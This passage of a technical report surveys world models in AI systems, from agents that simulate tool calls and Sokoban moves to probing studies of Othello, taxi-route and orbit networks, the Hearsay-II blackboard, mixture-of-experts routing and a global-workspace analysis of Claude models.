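Engineers can take part of the decision about when to simulate away from the agent. *MCP-Cosmos* (2026) presents an agent that simulates its calls to outside software tools before making any. The agent revises its plan after each simulated reply until the plan looks workable or the agent reaches a limit. A separate step then selects the plan to carry out. The survey *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) reports that this improved the success of tool calls and the accuracy of their settings on more than twenty tasks. It also cites Qian and colleagues' results and treats when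 to simulate and how to use the answer as the central open problem.

### Training agents to use predictions

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When and How Much to Imagine*, looked for a way to decide when a system should consult a world model, instead of always or never doing so. They used questions from the spatial-reasoning benchmark SAT and a world model that draws a scene as it would look after a few small turns or steps. Consulting the world model on every question raised accuracy from 62.0 to 66.6 percent and took about 30 times as long. If the system had used the simulated views only where they led to a correct answer, it would have reached 75.3 percent.

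They then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, one of the models that had rarely called the simulator in Qian and colleagues' test, to decide whether to simulate and which movements to try. A different model gave the answers. A correct answer added 1 point to the score, each simulated movement subtracted 0.1, and a wrong answer without a simulation subtracted 0.5. Without the penalty for wrongly skipping the simulator, the trained model skipped it too often, and accuracy was 62.7 percent instead of 77.3.

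GPT-4o answered 60.3 percent of questions correctly without simulation, 69.3 percent when the system always simulated, and 77.3 percent when the trained model controlled the simulator. The trained model still called the simulator on 92 percent of questions, so the gain probably came more from choosing better views than from skipping unnecessary ones. A test with GPT-4.1 also suggests this. It scored 74.0 percent with no simulator, 73.3 percent when it decided only whether to simulate, and 79.3 percent when it also planned the movements. The benefit was smaller in a navigation task, where an untrained version of the method raised success from 36.0 to 37.5 percent.

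An agent can also learn to make the predictions itself. *Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026) describes Agima, a single network that proposes a move, draws a picture of the result and uses the picture to choose its next move. Its developers trained it on Sokoban puzzles with two boxes and tested it on puzzles with four, showing it the real board once every five moves. It solved 40 percent of the four-box puzzles. The same starting network solved 2 percent when trained on the same two-box puzzles to choose moves without pictures.

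The developers also replaced Agima's pictures during the test. With blank pictures its success fell to 1 percent, though blank pictures might confuse any network trained on real ones. Substituting correct pictures was more informative. It made little difference in Sokoban but raised success from 37 to 81 percent in a version of Pacman. Agima can evidently use better predictions, whereas most of the models in Qian and colleagues' experiment did not benefit from having perfect ones.

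Further training that rewarded only success in the puzzle taught Agima when to look further ahead. Before this training, the first plan had failed in only 32 percent of the cases where Agima imagined a second. Afterwards the figure was 100 percent, so Agima considered an alternative only when its first plan was going to fail. In *Imagine-then-Plan*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) also let an agent vary how far ahead it looks, and report that it significantly outperformed the methods they compared it with.

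These results suggest that training can correct much of the poor use of simulation, at least on the kinds of task an agent has practised. None of these studies gave a newer general-purpose model an exact simulator and let it decide when to use the simulator, so they don't show whether such models still have the same faults. Agima uses the same network for its policy and its world model, so it loses the convenience of a separate simulator, which engineers can replace without changing the agent.

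## Tests for a world model inside language models

Agima learned to predict because its developers trained it to draw the result of each move. Language models instead learn to predict the next *token*, a unit of text such as a word or part of a word. Doing this well can still require information about the situation the text describes, since the words that follow "she tipped the full mug and" depend on what happens to liquid in a tipped mug. Zhu calls this possibility implicit world modelling. Researchers disagree about whether such a network forms one coherent model of its subject or collects many separate rules that happen to give the right next token. They mostly test this on games, street maps and orbits, where they know the true state and can check the network against it.

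### Reading activations and changing them

A network's *activations* are the numbers it computes at each layer for a particular input. A *probe* is a small separate program trained to predict a fact from them. For example, engineers could record the activations of the household robot's policy on thousands of trips with full and empty mugs, then train a probe to predict whether the mug is full. If the probe is accurate on new trips, the activations contain that information.

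A probe may decode information from a model's activations that the policy does not use. A powerful probe may also compute the answer itself from traces of the input, so researchers compare its accuracy with that of a probe on an untrained network with random weights.

An *intervention* tests whether the policy uses the information the probe detects. The engineers change the activations until the probe's output is "empty mug", then let the policy continue. If the robot now turns sharply while carrying a full mug, the information affects what it does.

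In this example, both methods find only a state representation, because neither tests whether the network can predict the next state from the current state and an action. Richens and colleagues' theorem does not show where in a network to look for such predictions.

### A board recovered from lists of moves

In Othello, two players place discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line, and the trapped discs change colour. A list of moves doesn't directly show the current colour of each disc, because a disc can change colour many times.

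In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of Othello moves, without giving it any information about the board or the rules. They trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 110,000 championship games. The first version's top prediction was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for the second and 93 percent for an untrained network. Memorization can't explain the first version's accuracy, because the error rate on test games with all four possible opening moves was still only 0.02 percent after the researchers removed every game with one of those openings from the training data.

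They then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. On the version trained on random games, the best probe misclassified about 1.7 percent of squares. On an untrained network, the same kind of probe misclassified about 25 percent.

The researchers took 1,000 positions and edited the network's activations so that the probe's output changed for one square. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting missed legal moves and predicted illegal moves as errors. The edit reduced the average number of errors per position from 2.68 to 0.12. In another 1,000 cases, where no legal game could reach the altered board, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The researchers had to repeat the edit at several layers because later layers otherwise partly restored the old board.

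Othello-GPT therefore has a state representation and uses it, but the evidence that it has a world model is weaker. Its activations reflect which discs past moves have flipped, but Li and colleagues did not test whether the network computes the board that would result from a move not yet made. The network needs only the current board to list the legal moves.

Their simplest probes, which add up weighted activations, were wrong about at least 20 percent of squares. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues got such probes to work by labelling discs as the current player's or the opponent's instead of black or white. A failed probe may mean only that researchers looked for the information in the wrong form. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard repeated the experiment with seven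 language models, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5. They recovered the board with up to 99 percent accuracy and found similar board features across the models.

### Taxi routes through an impossible Manhattan

Legal moves can be weak evidence that a network represents the state of a game correctly. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picks columns at random and stores nothing about the board will make legal moves in more than 99 percent of positions, because the columns are rarely full.

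They therefore devised two tests that use longer continuations. The *compression* test takes two routes that reach the same place and checks whether the network allows the same continuations after both. The *distinction* test takes routes to two different places and checks whether the network picks out continuations that are possible from one but not the other. A perfect score on each test is 1.

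The researchers applied the tests to networks trained on taxi directions in Manhattan. Each training example gave a starting point, a destination and a list of turns such as "north" or "southwest". The street map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. The first network learned from shortest routes, the second from shortest routes on maps with slightly altered distances, and the third from random walks. All three almost always predicted a legal next turn, and 97 percent of the first network's routes were the shortest possible.

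The table's last two columns show how often a network completed a valid route when the researchers replaced some of its turns with other legal ones. The percentage is the chance of a replacement at each turn.

| Training routes | Intersection read by probe | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes, 10% detours | Valid routes, 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 8% | 0% |
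| Shortest, altered distances | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% | 74% |

The network trained on shortest routes was fragile even when detours were rare. With a 1 percent chance of a detour at each turn, 69 percent of its routes were valid. Its training routes averaged about 38 turns, and about 68 percent of routes that long would contain no detour (0.99³⁸). So a single detour was probably enough to make a route invalid in most cases.

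Vafa and colleagues also drew the map that best fitted each network's routes. Even the random-walk network's map had streets that ran in impossible directions and crossed over others like flyovers. As a control, they randomly mislabelled turns in correct routes, matching the network's error rate. The resulting map was much closer to the real one, so occasional mislabelled turns alone could not explain the network's errors.

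On the same tests, the version of Othello-GPT trained on random games did well and coped with forced moves, while the version trained on championship games did badly and failed as soon as the researchers introduced forced moves. In both Othello and driving, the networks learned more of the underlying structure from varied examples than from skilled ones, which rarely show what happens after a bad move.

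### A good map with a weak position signal

Two years later, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the internals of the random-walk network and reached a different conclusion about it. Errors in a network's routes could come from an inaccurate map, but they could also come from incorrectly tracking its position on an accurate one.

The researchers found a pattern of activations for each intersection. Using these patterns, they could read the taxi's position with at least 90 percent accuracy at 99.6 percent of intersections. They then replaced the pattern for the taxi's current intersection with the pattern for another intersection, next to the destination. At 94 percent of the intersections they tested, the network usually responded with the turn that led from the new position to the destination.

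Another test came closer to the definition of a world model because it isolated the step from a state and an action to the next state, which the Othello experiments had not done. Beckmann and colleagues inserted the pattern for an intersection, gave the network a turn, and checked which intersection's pattern grew most. The correct next intersection ranked first for 77 percent of streets and in the top five for 93 percent.

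The network also had a separate signal for the direction of the destination. When the researchers removed it, the taxi still made legal turns but rarely reached distant destinations, so a model of the streets was not enough to choose a good route.

They traced the illegal turns to the way the network stores its position. The network's patterns for more than 4,500 intersections vary mostly within 244 dimensions, so they overlap. Normally the signal for the true intersection stands out, but it weakens when the taxi has made many turns and is still far from its destination, which rarely happens in training. The pattern for a wrong intersection can then become stronger and favour a turn that is legal there but not at the taxi's real position. Intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar patterns, so many of these confusions are harmless. The network can also recover by using its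 record of recent positions.

If this explanation is right, strengthening the correct position signal should improve several kinds of behaviour at once, and it did. The share of ordinary test rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 percent, success with frequent detours from 63 to 72 percent, and the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69. This supports the explanation, but many rides with detours still failed, and strengthening the signal relied on the researchers' own record of where the taxi was.

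The two networks trained on shortest routes remain a problem for the idea that good prediction produces a good map. Beckmann and colleagues could read the position with 90 percent accuracy at only 13 percent of intersections in one network and 17 percent in the other. Vafa and colleagues' probes had done much better on these networks, getting over 90 percent of positions correct on average, but they used a different method and did not require high accuracy at each intersection. Both networks had a signal for the direction of the destination. They may have learned good routes between familiar places without learning most of the streets in a form that works after a detour.

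### Planets without gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network can apply what it has learned to a new task. They trained a network with 109 million parameters on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted new orbits almost perfectly.

Newton's law explains these orbits by a force between the planet and the sun, F ∝ m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. The researchers trained the network further on a small number of correct forces and asked it to predict the rest. If it had already learned the masses, distances and velocities behind the orbits, it should have needed few examples.

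The model's predictions were poor. The researchers used a program to search for a formula that fit them, and it found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. None was Newton's law, and one, F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), does not depend on distance. As a check, the researchers ran the same search on predictions from a simple method that was given the true masses, positions and velocities, and the search recovered Newton's law all five times.

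The strange formulas may not be laws the network used, because almost any formula fitted to bad predictions will look strange. The network also had little chance to learn a planet's mass from its orbit, because the mass hardly affects the planet's path around a much heavier sun. The researchers allowed for this by supplying two correct forces from each test system in the formula experiment. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, and the results were just as poor.

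Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (*From Kepler to Newton*, 2026) blame much of the failure on how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token. At the start of training, the network's representations of neighbouring intervals were no more alike than those of intervals on opposite sides of the solar system. The network learned only roughly how the intervals were ordered, and without accurate distances it could not compute a force that depends on distance.

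Liu and colleagues gave their own networks plain numbers instead, with some noise added in training so that errors would not build up. What these networks learned then depended on how many past positions they received. With 100 positions, probes could read the shape of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly, but the force less well. With only two positions the pattern reversed, and the force was almost perfectly readable. The reason is visible in the approximate equation of motion

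r(t+Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t−Δt) + a(t)Δt²,

where r is now the planet's position, Δt the time between observations and a its acceleration, which is proportional to the force. A network that receives the two earlier positions has only the acceleration left to work out.

The network with 100 positions predicted distant points better, so fitting an ellipse worked well for its task. This method resembles Johannes Kepler's geometric account of orbits, which came before Newton's. A network can therefore have a coherent model that differs from the one researchers test for. But Liu and colleagues only probed for the force. They did not change the network's representation of the force to see whether the predictions changed accordingly, or test whether their networks did better at new tasks.

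None of these orbit networks has a world model in the sense used here, because planets take no actions. Vafa and colleagues define a world model as a rule that assigns each input to a state, which this report calls a state representation. They tested whether a network uses one state representation for several tasks.

### One imperfect model or many local rules

These results could mean that the network learns a coherent model but sometimes fails to use it properly, or that it learns many local rules that work together on familiar inputs. Suppose the household robot always turns gently with a full mug in the kitchen and in the hall. It might use one model of how tea sloshes or a separate rule for each room. The two are hard to tell apart until the robot has to do something unfamiliar, such as carry soup through a garden.

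The random-walk taxi network fits the first reading best, because a single correction improved its behaviour on three tests. The orbit network and the taxi networks trained on shortest routes fit the second better. Vafa and colleagues also found signs of local rules in Othello. They took networks that had already learned the game and trained them to report the whole board. The reported boards often contained errors but still had the same legal next moves as the real boards. The networks had apparently kept enough of the board for their original task and lost some of the rest. The paper cites separate work that describes the computations inside an Othello network as a "bag of heuristics".

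Affordances, the actions a state allows, complicate this evidence. Beckmann and colleagues found that the random-walk taxi network also groups places with the same legal turns, yet can still tell the individual places apart. Early in training, they could read the legal turns from a smaller version of the network before they could reliably read exact positions. Grouping states by their legal moves may therefore be an early stage of learning a map as well as a substitute for one.

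Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) give a more general version of the second reading in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*. They call a representation *fractured* if a network stores the same idea in several disconnected pieces, and *entangled* if things that should be independent affect each other. Their main example is a pair of networks that draw identical-looking pictures of a skull. The first, a small network, came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing which ones to vary further. The researchers trained the second in the usual way to produce the same picture.

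The two networks produce the same image of a skull but represent it very differently. The Picbreeder network computes both sides of the skull together, and changing one connection can open the mouth or make the skull wink. In the conventionally trained network, symmetry appears only in the final layer, and changing a connection distorts the image in meaningless ways. A network can therefore produce perfect output on every input without having an orderly representation.

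The argument extends to language models mostly by analogy. Kumar and colleagues offer one example from GPT-3, a 2020 language model, which correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials but answered 10 for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese every time. This suggests that its arithmetic depended on the objects being counted. The researchers acknowledge that such errors become rarer as models grow, but argue that the underlying fracture may remain. That may be true, but it means that good performance can't count against the hypothesis, and only studies of a model's internal workings can settle it.

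Features shared across languages and images are evidence on the other side, because they show that some concepts aren't completely split up by language. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic described a feature (a recurring pattern of activations) in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. In 2025, they reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku used partly the same features to find the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. A shared feature for a bridge is part of a state representation, but it doesn't predict what would happen if someone closed the bridge.

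### Language models in general use

The experiments on taxis and orbits used networks that were each trained from scratch on one subject, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters. Yuan and Søgaard trained existing types of language model on Othello. None of these experiments probed or edited the activations of a leading general-purpose model of 2026, so they can't establish whether such a model contains a coherent world model.

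Vafa and colleagues gave eight general-purpose language models puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had one solution, but it often judged further statements differently after two sets of clues that left the same arrangements possible. It scored only 0.21 on compression, which measures this kind of consistency. The best compression score was 0.53, from Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion parameters.

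In a small version of the orbit test, Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's positions at 450 times and the size of the force at ten of them. The models predicted most of the other forces incorrectly. Vafa and colleagues did not tell them that the numbers were forces, so a model could have known Newton's law but failed to recognise that it applied.

One test of newer models is to have them write down a world model. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026), models including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol wrote programs that simulate games. Of 135 programs, 134 passed the checks that they would run properly, but only 28 exactly matched the structure of the reference version. The most common error was adding structure missing from the reference. According to the paper, when all the models differ from the reference, the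 game may allow several reasonable descriptions. A model may also write a good simulator without using anything similar to choose its own next word, or predict well despite writing a bad one.

Training can also encourage a network to predict states. Beckmann and colleagues compared two small networks trained on taxi routes, one of which also had to predict its own next internal state. Their probe identified the next intersection for 95 percent of streets when applied to that network and 82 percent when applied to the other. The two networks handled detours about equally well, with success rates of 78.5 and 77.5 percent, so the better record of the streets brought little practical benefit.

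### How far a predicting network meets the five requirements

The evidence is strongest for the first requirement, one shared state. Othello-GPT and the random-walk taxi network each have a record of the current position that affects their predictions, but each performs only one function. The orbit network performed two, but learning to predict paths helped it little with forces. A general-purpose model would need to use the same record for conversation, arithmetic and planning. Shared features are a step towards that, as is the workspace researchers have reported in a Claude model.

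Each of these networks has one small set of possible outputs, such as eight directions and a stop signal, so they hardly test the requirement of one action space. The street test provides evidence of prediction, but only one step ahead and in a world where each turn has only one possible result. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) describes language models in general as often "reactive rather than truly predictive".

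The taxi network chooses between actions by favouring legal turns towards its destination. Beckmann and colleagues found no sign that it compares the outcomes of whole routes, and choosing turns by direction alone can lead a taxi into a dead end.

Corrections change only part of such a network. The taxi network can recover its position after an error, but its map is fixed once training ends, so it can't update the map during a ride if a street closes. Further training could change the map, and the benefit would depend on how the network stores its information. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a network with separate mechanisms for arithmetic in calculus and in physics. If it learns a better method for one, the other will not improve.

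## Specialist modules that share a workspace

Engineers can make separate mechanisms, such as the two for arithmetic in Kumar and colleagues' example, less isolated by giving them a common store. A *shared workspace* is a store of limited size that specialist modules write to and all of them can read. It lets the modules use each other's results, even if none of them predicts what an action will do.

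### Hearsay-II and its blackboard

Between 1973 and 1976, researchers at Carnegie-Mellon University built Hearsay-II, which answered spoken questions about a collection of computer science abstracts and had a vocabulary of 1,011 words. The previous system, Hearsay-I, had a vocabulary of fewer than 100 words, according to Erman and Lesser in *The Hearsay-II Speech Understanding System*.

Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues explain in *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* (1980) that speech is ambiguous at every level. A listener who can't distinguish "till" from "tell" or "rings" from "brings" has four possible phrases to consider: "till Bob rings", "till Bob brings", "tell Bob rings" and "tell Bob brings". If each module in a chain passed on only its best guess, the chain could lose the right word before grammar could be used to identify it.

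Hearsay-II instead kept many guesses, or *hypotheses*, on a *blackboard*, a database with separate levels for segments of sound, syllables, words, word sequences and phrases. Each hypothesis had a label, a start and end time, and a credibility rating from 0 to 100. Specialist programs called *knowledge sources* read, added and changed hypotheses without calling one another directly.

Each knowledge source had an action and a condition that triggered it. For example, new syllables on the blackboard triggered the program that proposed words. Many actions were usually waiting at once, so a *scheduler* estimated how useful each would be and ran the one with the highest priority.

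### One question, from sound to sentence

Erman and colleagues trace how the system understood "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?", a 2.25-second question about who wrote some articles.

1. One knowledge source cut the recording into segments and compared each with 98 speech sounds. Others grouped the segments into syllables and looked up words that contained them.
2. This produced 90 word hypotheses. Only four were correct: "are", "by", "and" and "Feldman".
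3. Another knowledge source joined words that could be neighbours. It posted "are" at the start of the question (rated 97) and "and Feldman" at the end (90), along with two wrong guesses, "eight" (85) and "Shaw and Marvin" (75).
4. The grammar allowed 292 words after "are", and a comparison with the sound ruled out 277 of them. The best match was "Reddy", at 85. The correct word, "any", scored 65.
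5. The scheduler turned to the end of the question. Of the 100 words that could come before "and Feldman", 24 fitted the sound, and "Feigenbaum" scored highest. "By" then fitted slightly better than "about" in front of it.
6. The grammar allowed "any" before "by Feigenbaum and Feldman". The program that added it found that "any" was also the last word of another phrase on the blackboard, "are any", and merged the two into a complete sentence.
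7. The system explored rivals such as "are Reddy cited by" until none looked promising. It then accepted the sentence and turned it into a database query.

The system would have chosen the wrong word if it had gone only by the sound after "are". It recovered because work from the other end of the question was on the same blackboard.

In a test on 23 new sentences from one speaker, Hearsay-II misinterpreted 9 percent, or about two sentences. It got at least one word wrong in 19 percent, but some of those errors did not change the meaning. With so few sentences, the true error rate could be much higher or lower.

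### What the scheduler and the blackboard contributed

In one experiment on an earlier version, the error rate was 29 percent with the scheduler and 48 percent when the system ran every waiting action without ranking them. The scheduler also more than halved the processing time. In another experiment, the error rate was 33 percent when the system started from the most credible word sequences anywhere in the sentence, compared with 53 percent when it worked from left to right.

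Selecting the most promising hypotheses helped only where the ratings were reliable. The program that proposed words from syllables found only about 75 percent of the words spoken, and on average a correct word ranked between fourth and fifth among the candidates. The researchers found that selecting hypotheses early at this level did harm, so they had the system finish each lower level before starting the next.

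The blackboard also made Hearsay-II easy to change. The team developed about 40 knowledge sources, with one or two people working on each. The first complete set, in January 1976, got more than 90 percent of sentences wrong with a vocabulary of 250 words. By September the team had replaced it with a substantially different set. In Clark and Baldwin's terms, the format of the hypotheses was a design rule, and the methods inside each knowledge source were hidden.

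This format did not suit the work done inside individual knowledge sources. Most knowledge sources used their own data structures for that work, such as a table showing which of the 1,011 words could follow which. According to Erman and colleagues, attempts to move this work onto the blackboard either failed or made the system intolerably slow.

Harpy, another speech system from the same university, took the opposite approach. A program compiled the grammar, the pronunciations and the rules for how words run together into one network of 15,000 nodes in advance. To recognise a sentence, Harpy searched for the path through this network that best matched the sound. Harpy misinterpreted 5 percent of sentences, compared with 9 percent for Hearsay-II, and needed about a third as much computation.

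Erman and colleagues suggest three reasons for Harpy's greater accuracy. It could search more of the possibilities, it had better rules for the joins between words, and its developers had tuned it more. Only the first follows directly from the design, though Harpy's test runs also needed less computation, which made tuning easier. They also thought that new kinds of knowledge would be hard to fit into Harpy's network, which took 13 hours to compile. They advised compiling a problem's solution once a good method is known, and using a flexible system like Hearsay-II until then.

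### Global workspace theory

In the 1980s, the psychologist Bernard Baars drew on blackboard systems to develop *global workspace theory*, a theory of consciousness. It proposes that the brain has many specialised processes that work in parallel, mostly unconsciously, and that information becomes conscious when it enters a workspace that makes it available to all of them. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) describes the workspace as a common space of fixed capacity. Attention controls what enters, and working memory keeps it there and manipulates it. After Baars, Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues developed a version based on networks of neurons.

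The limit on capacity matters more in Baars's theory than in Hearsay-II, whose blackboard held 90 rival words for a six-word question. Hearsay-II limited which actions could run, whereas Baars's theory limits what the specialists can share. The household robot could share that the mug is full without sharing thousands of wheel readings. This keeps irrelevant detail from the other functions, but they lose access to anything that attention wrongly leaves out.

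### Routers and experts in trained networks

The designers of Hearsay-II decided what each knowledge source would do. In a modular neural network, training can decide this instead. Such a network often has the form

y = g(r(x)).

The *router* r picks modules for an input x and runs them on it, and the function g combines their outputs into the result y.

A *mixture-of-experts* layer, common in large language models, works in this way. It contains several small networks, called experts, and a router that gives each of them a score for every token. Suppose there are eight experts and the router runs the two with the highest scores. If expert 2 scores 2.0 and expert 5 scores 1.0, a standard formula turns the scores into weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and the layer's output is

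y = 0.73 E₂(x) + 0.27 E₅(x).

Each token uses only a quarter of the experts' parameters, so the model can store more without a matching increase in computation.

Nothing in the training requires each expert to handle one subject, such as chemistry or French. The router learns whatever division reduces errors in predicting the next token. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven use, which discourages the router from sending all of a long chemistry text to one expert. The router also chooses a pair of experts separately for each token in every such layer. With 28 possible pairs per layer, the network can spread its knowledge of chemistry over many combinations.

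Mistral AI looked for specialisation in its language model Mixtral, whose router picks two of eight experts in each layer. It reported in 2024 that the router chose experts in similar proportions for texts on biology and philosophy. The choice depended more on syntax, such as the indentation in program code. Engineers who want recognisable modules can define them in advance. *MAMMOTH* (2024), a toolkit for building translation systems, concentrates on such designs.

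These experts have separate parameters but are tightly coupled. They are trained together, and replacing one with an expert from another model would not work because the new expert's inputs and outputs would have different meanings.

### Whether networks learn to divide the work

Language doesn't divide neatly into separate tasks, so an overlap between experts could just reflect the data. *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* (Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie, 2022) avoided this problem by using data generated from known rules. Each example followed one of several rules, and the input indicated which. The ideal modular network would therefore use a separate module for each rule.

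One study compared a single network with several modular ones. One modular network received the correct assignment of rules to modules, and the others had to learn it along with the task. The network with the correct assignment generally did best, especially when there were many rules. The modular networks that learned their own assignment did not specialise well and had only a modest advantage over the single network.

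One problem was *collapse*, in which the router neglects some modules. A module that happens to do slightly better early on receives more examples, improves, and then receives even more. A module can also end up handling parts of several rules. The experiment shows that a modular structure can help, but ordinary end-to-end training often does not find the right division even when one exists.

The ideal division of work was known because the tasks were small and artificial, but for the same reason it is unclear how much large models lose by dividing work differently. For functions that have much in common, such as driving and carrying, an overlap might also be better than a strict division.

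### Modules that compete to write

A router selects which modules run, but it does not give them a shared memory. *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace* (Goyal et al., 2021) adds one based on Baars's theory. At each step, the specialist modules process their own information, and the network scores how relevant each module's information is. Only the highest-scoring modules write to a small number of memory slots, and then all the modules read the updated slots.

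A shared workspace reduces the number of connections. If 20 specialists each send a message to all the others, 380 messages pass at every step. With a workspace, there are at most 20 writes and 20 reads. The specialists also all read the same content, whereas separate messages may give them conflicting information.

In one test, networks had to decide whether the centres of three clusters of dots in an image formed an equilateral triangle. No single part of the image contains the answer. Networks with a shared workspace did better than a standard design in which every part exchanges information with every other. Goyal and colleagues argue from this and other tasks that the workspace's limited capacity is useful because it encourages modules to specialise and helps to coordinate them.

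Competition for the workspace is therefore one possible response to the poor specialisation that Mittal and colleagues found. But the two papers used different tasks and networks, so they don't show that a workspace would have led Mittal and colleagues' modules to find the ideal division.

### A workspace that nobody designed

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., Anthropic, July 2026) reports that the company's Claude models contain something similar to a workspace, although nobody built one into them. Gurnee and colleagues mainly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5 and checked key results on two other models.

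Such a model has a vector called the *residual stream* for each token of the text, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. Most of its contents serve narrow purposes, such as tracking a word's part of speech. The researchers looked for a smaller set of contents that the model could both put into words and use for many purposes.

Their method, the *Jacobian lens*, measures how a small change in the residual stream at one layer affects the final layer, both at the current token and at later ones. They averaged this effect over 1,000 texts:

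J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h.

Here h and h_final are the residual stream at the layer under study and at the last layer. They used J to derive a direction for each word or part of a word in the model's vocabulary. If the residual stream points partly along the "spider" direction, the model is more disposed to output "spider", now or later. Averaging over many texts separates this general disposition from the effects of a particular sentence. The *J-space* consists of all combinations of a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25.

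### Swapping one thought for another

When Claude completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the question nor the answer. The researchers swapped the strengths of the "spider" and "ant" directions and left the rest of the residual stream unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with a similar unspoken step, such swaps produced the matching new answer 70 percent of the time for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 percent for Haiku 4.5.

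The lens selects these directions for their effect on the model's words, so a link between the two is unsurprising. The researchers therefore also measured the model's representation of each concept without the lens, then split it into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. They swapped an item the model had been asked to think of and name, such as a sport, in one test and the unspoken step in answering a question in another.

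| What the researchers swapped | New item among the model's top five answers | Answer matched the new unspoken step |
|---|---|---|
| The lens's own directions | 88% | 60% |
| The part inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| The remainder | 5% | 28% |

The part inside the J-space accounted for 6 to 7 percent of the variation in the first kind of representation and roughly 10 to 15 percent in the second, but it produced most of the effect. When the researchers also held the relevant J-space contents fixed, swapping the rest of the representation changed the answer in only 6 percent of the questions with an unspoken step.

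A workspace should also make the same content available for different purposes. The researchers made the same swap of "France" for "China" in questions about the country's capital, language and continent, and all three answers changed to match. Across 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap worked 76 times, and 101 times when its strength was doubled. It worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them there in a form that the lens doesn't detect.

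### Tasks that bypass the J-space

Other processing used the same information without going through the J-space. When the model read a Spanish passage and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space, it named French as the language and Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and could detect a French sentence the researchers had inserted into it.

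The researchers also removed the ten most active J-space directions at each token across a range of layers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could still classify sentiment, answer multiple-choice questions and find answers in a text about as well as before. But it did worse than the smaller Haiku 4.5 at translation, summaries, analogies and multi-step questions. Its performance on mathematics problems fell much less when it could write out its working, probably because the text stored the intermediate results.

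These results fit the theory's distinction between automatic and deliberate processing, but there are two reasons for caution. Most of the unaffected tasks had short answers that the model could choose or copy, while many of the affected ones required it to write freely, which gave a small disturbance more chances to cause an error. The researchers also suggest that "automatic" could be defined, for a language model, as independent of the J-space. Automatic tasks would then bypass the J-space by definition, so finding that they do would not be evidence for the theory.

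### Capacity, broadcast and differences from the brain

The J-space also has some of the structure that the theory predicts. Its contents become meaningful about a third of the way through the network, and the next word of output replaces them shortly before the end. Between these points, about 25 directions are typically active, and they account for at most 10 percent of the variation in the residual stream.

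Several directions can represent one idea, so the researchers tested capacity with lists of words. When the words were unrelated, about six of the words the model had read were present at a time, and only one or two in any single layer. When all the words were animals, almost all 80 were present by the time the model had read the first few. The model was apparently representing the category rather than each animal separately. When the list switched to colours, the animals soon disappeared.

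The network's later parts amplify J-space directions up to about ten times as strongly as random ones. A small group of attention heads, which carry information between tokens, selectively passes on J-space content. Researchers planted a concept in the J-space and asked the model whether it had detected one. Disabling the top 1 percent of these heads reduced correct reports from 54 to 9 percent, but disabling random heads in the same layers did not. Disabling the top heads changed the model's next-word prediction at only 5 percent of tokens, compared with 2 percent for the random heads.

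Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that the model has the full architecture of Baars's theory. The J-space has the shared content of a workspace, but they found no clearly separate specialists outside it like the modules in Hearsay-II and Goyal and colleagues' networks. Information also moves forward through the layers instead of looping back as it does in the brain. It is unclear whether the competition for space resembles the sudden, all-or-nothing entry in Dehaene's version of the theory. The lens is approximate and covers only single-token concepts.

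Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* contains invited responses from outside experts. Two of them, Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, helped develop the neuronal version of the theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) explain that they exchanged several rounds of questions with one of the researchers, and that the report changed partly in response. Experts therefore questioned the report's claims before publication, but this was not an independent replication. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an openly available model and concludes that the findings neither establish nor rule out subjective experience in Claude.

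### What a workspace supplies and what it lacks

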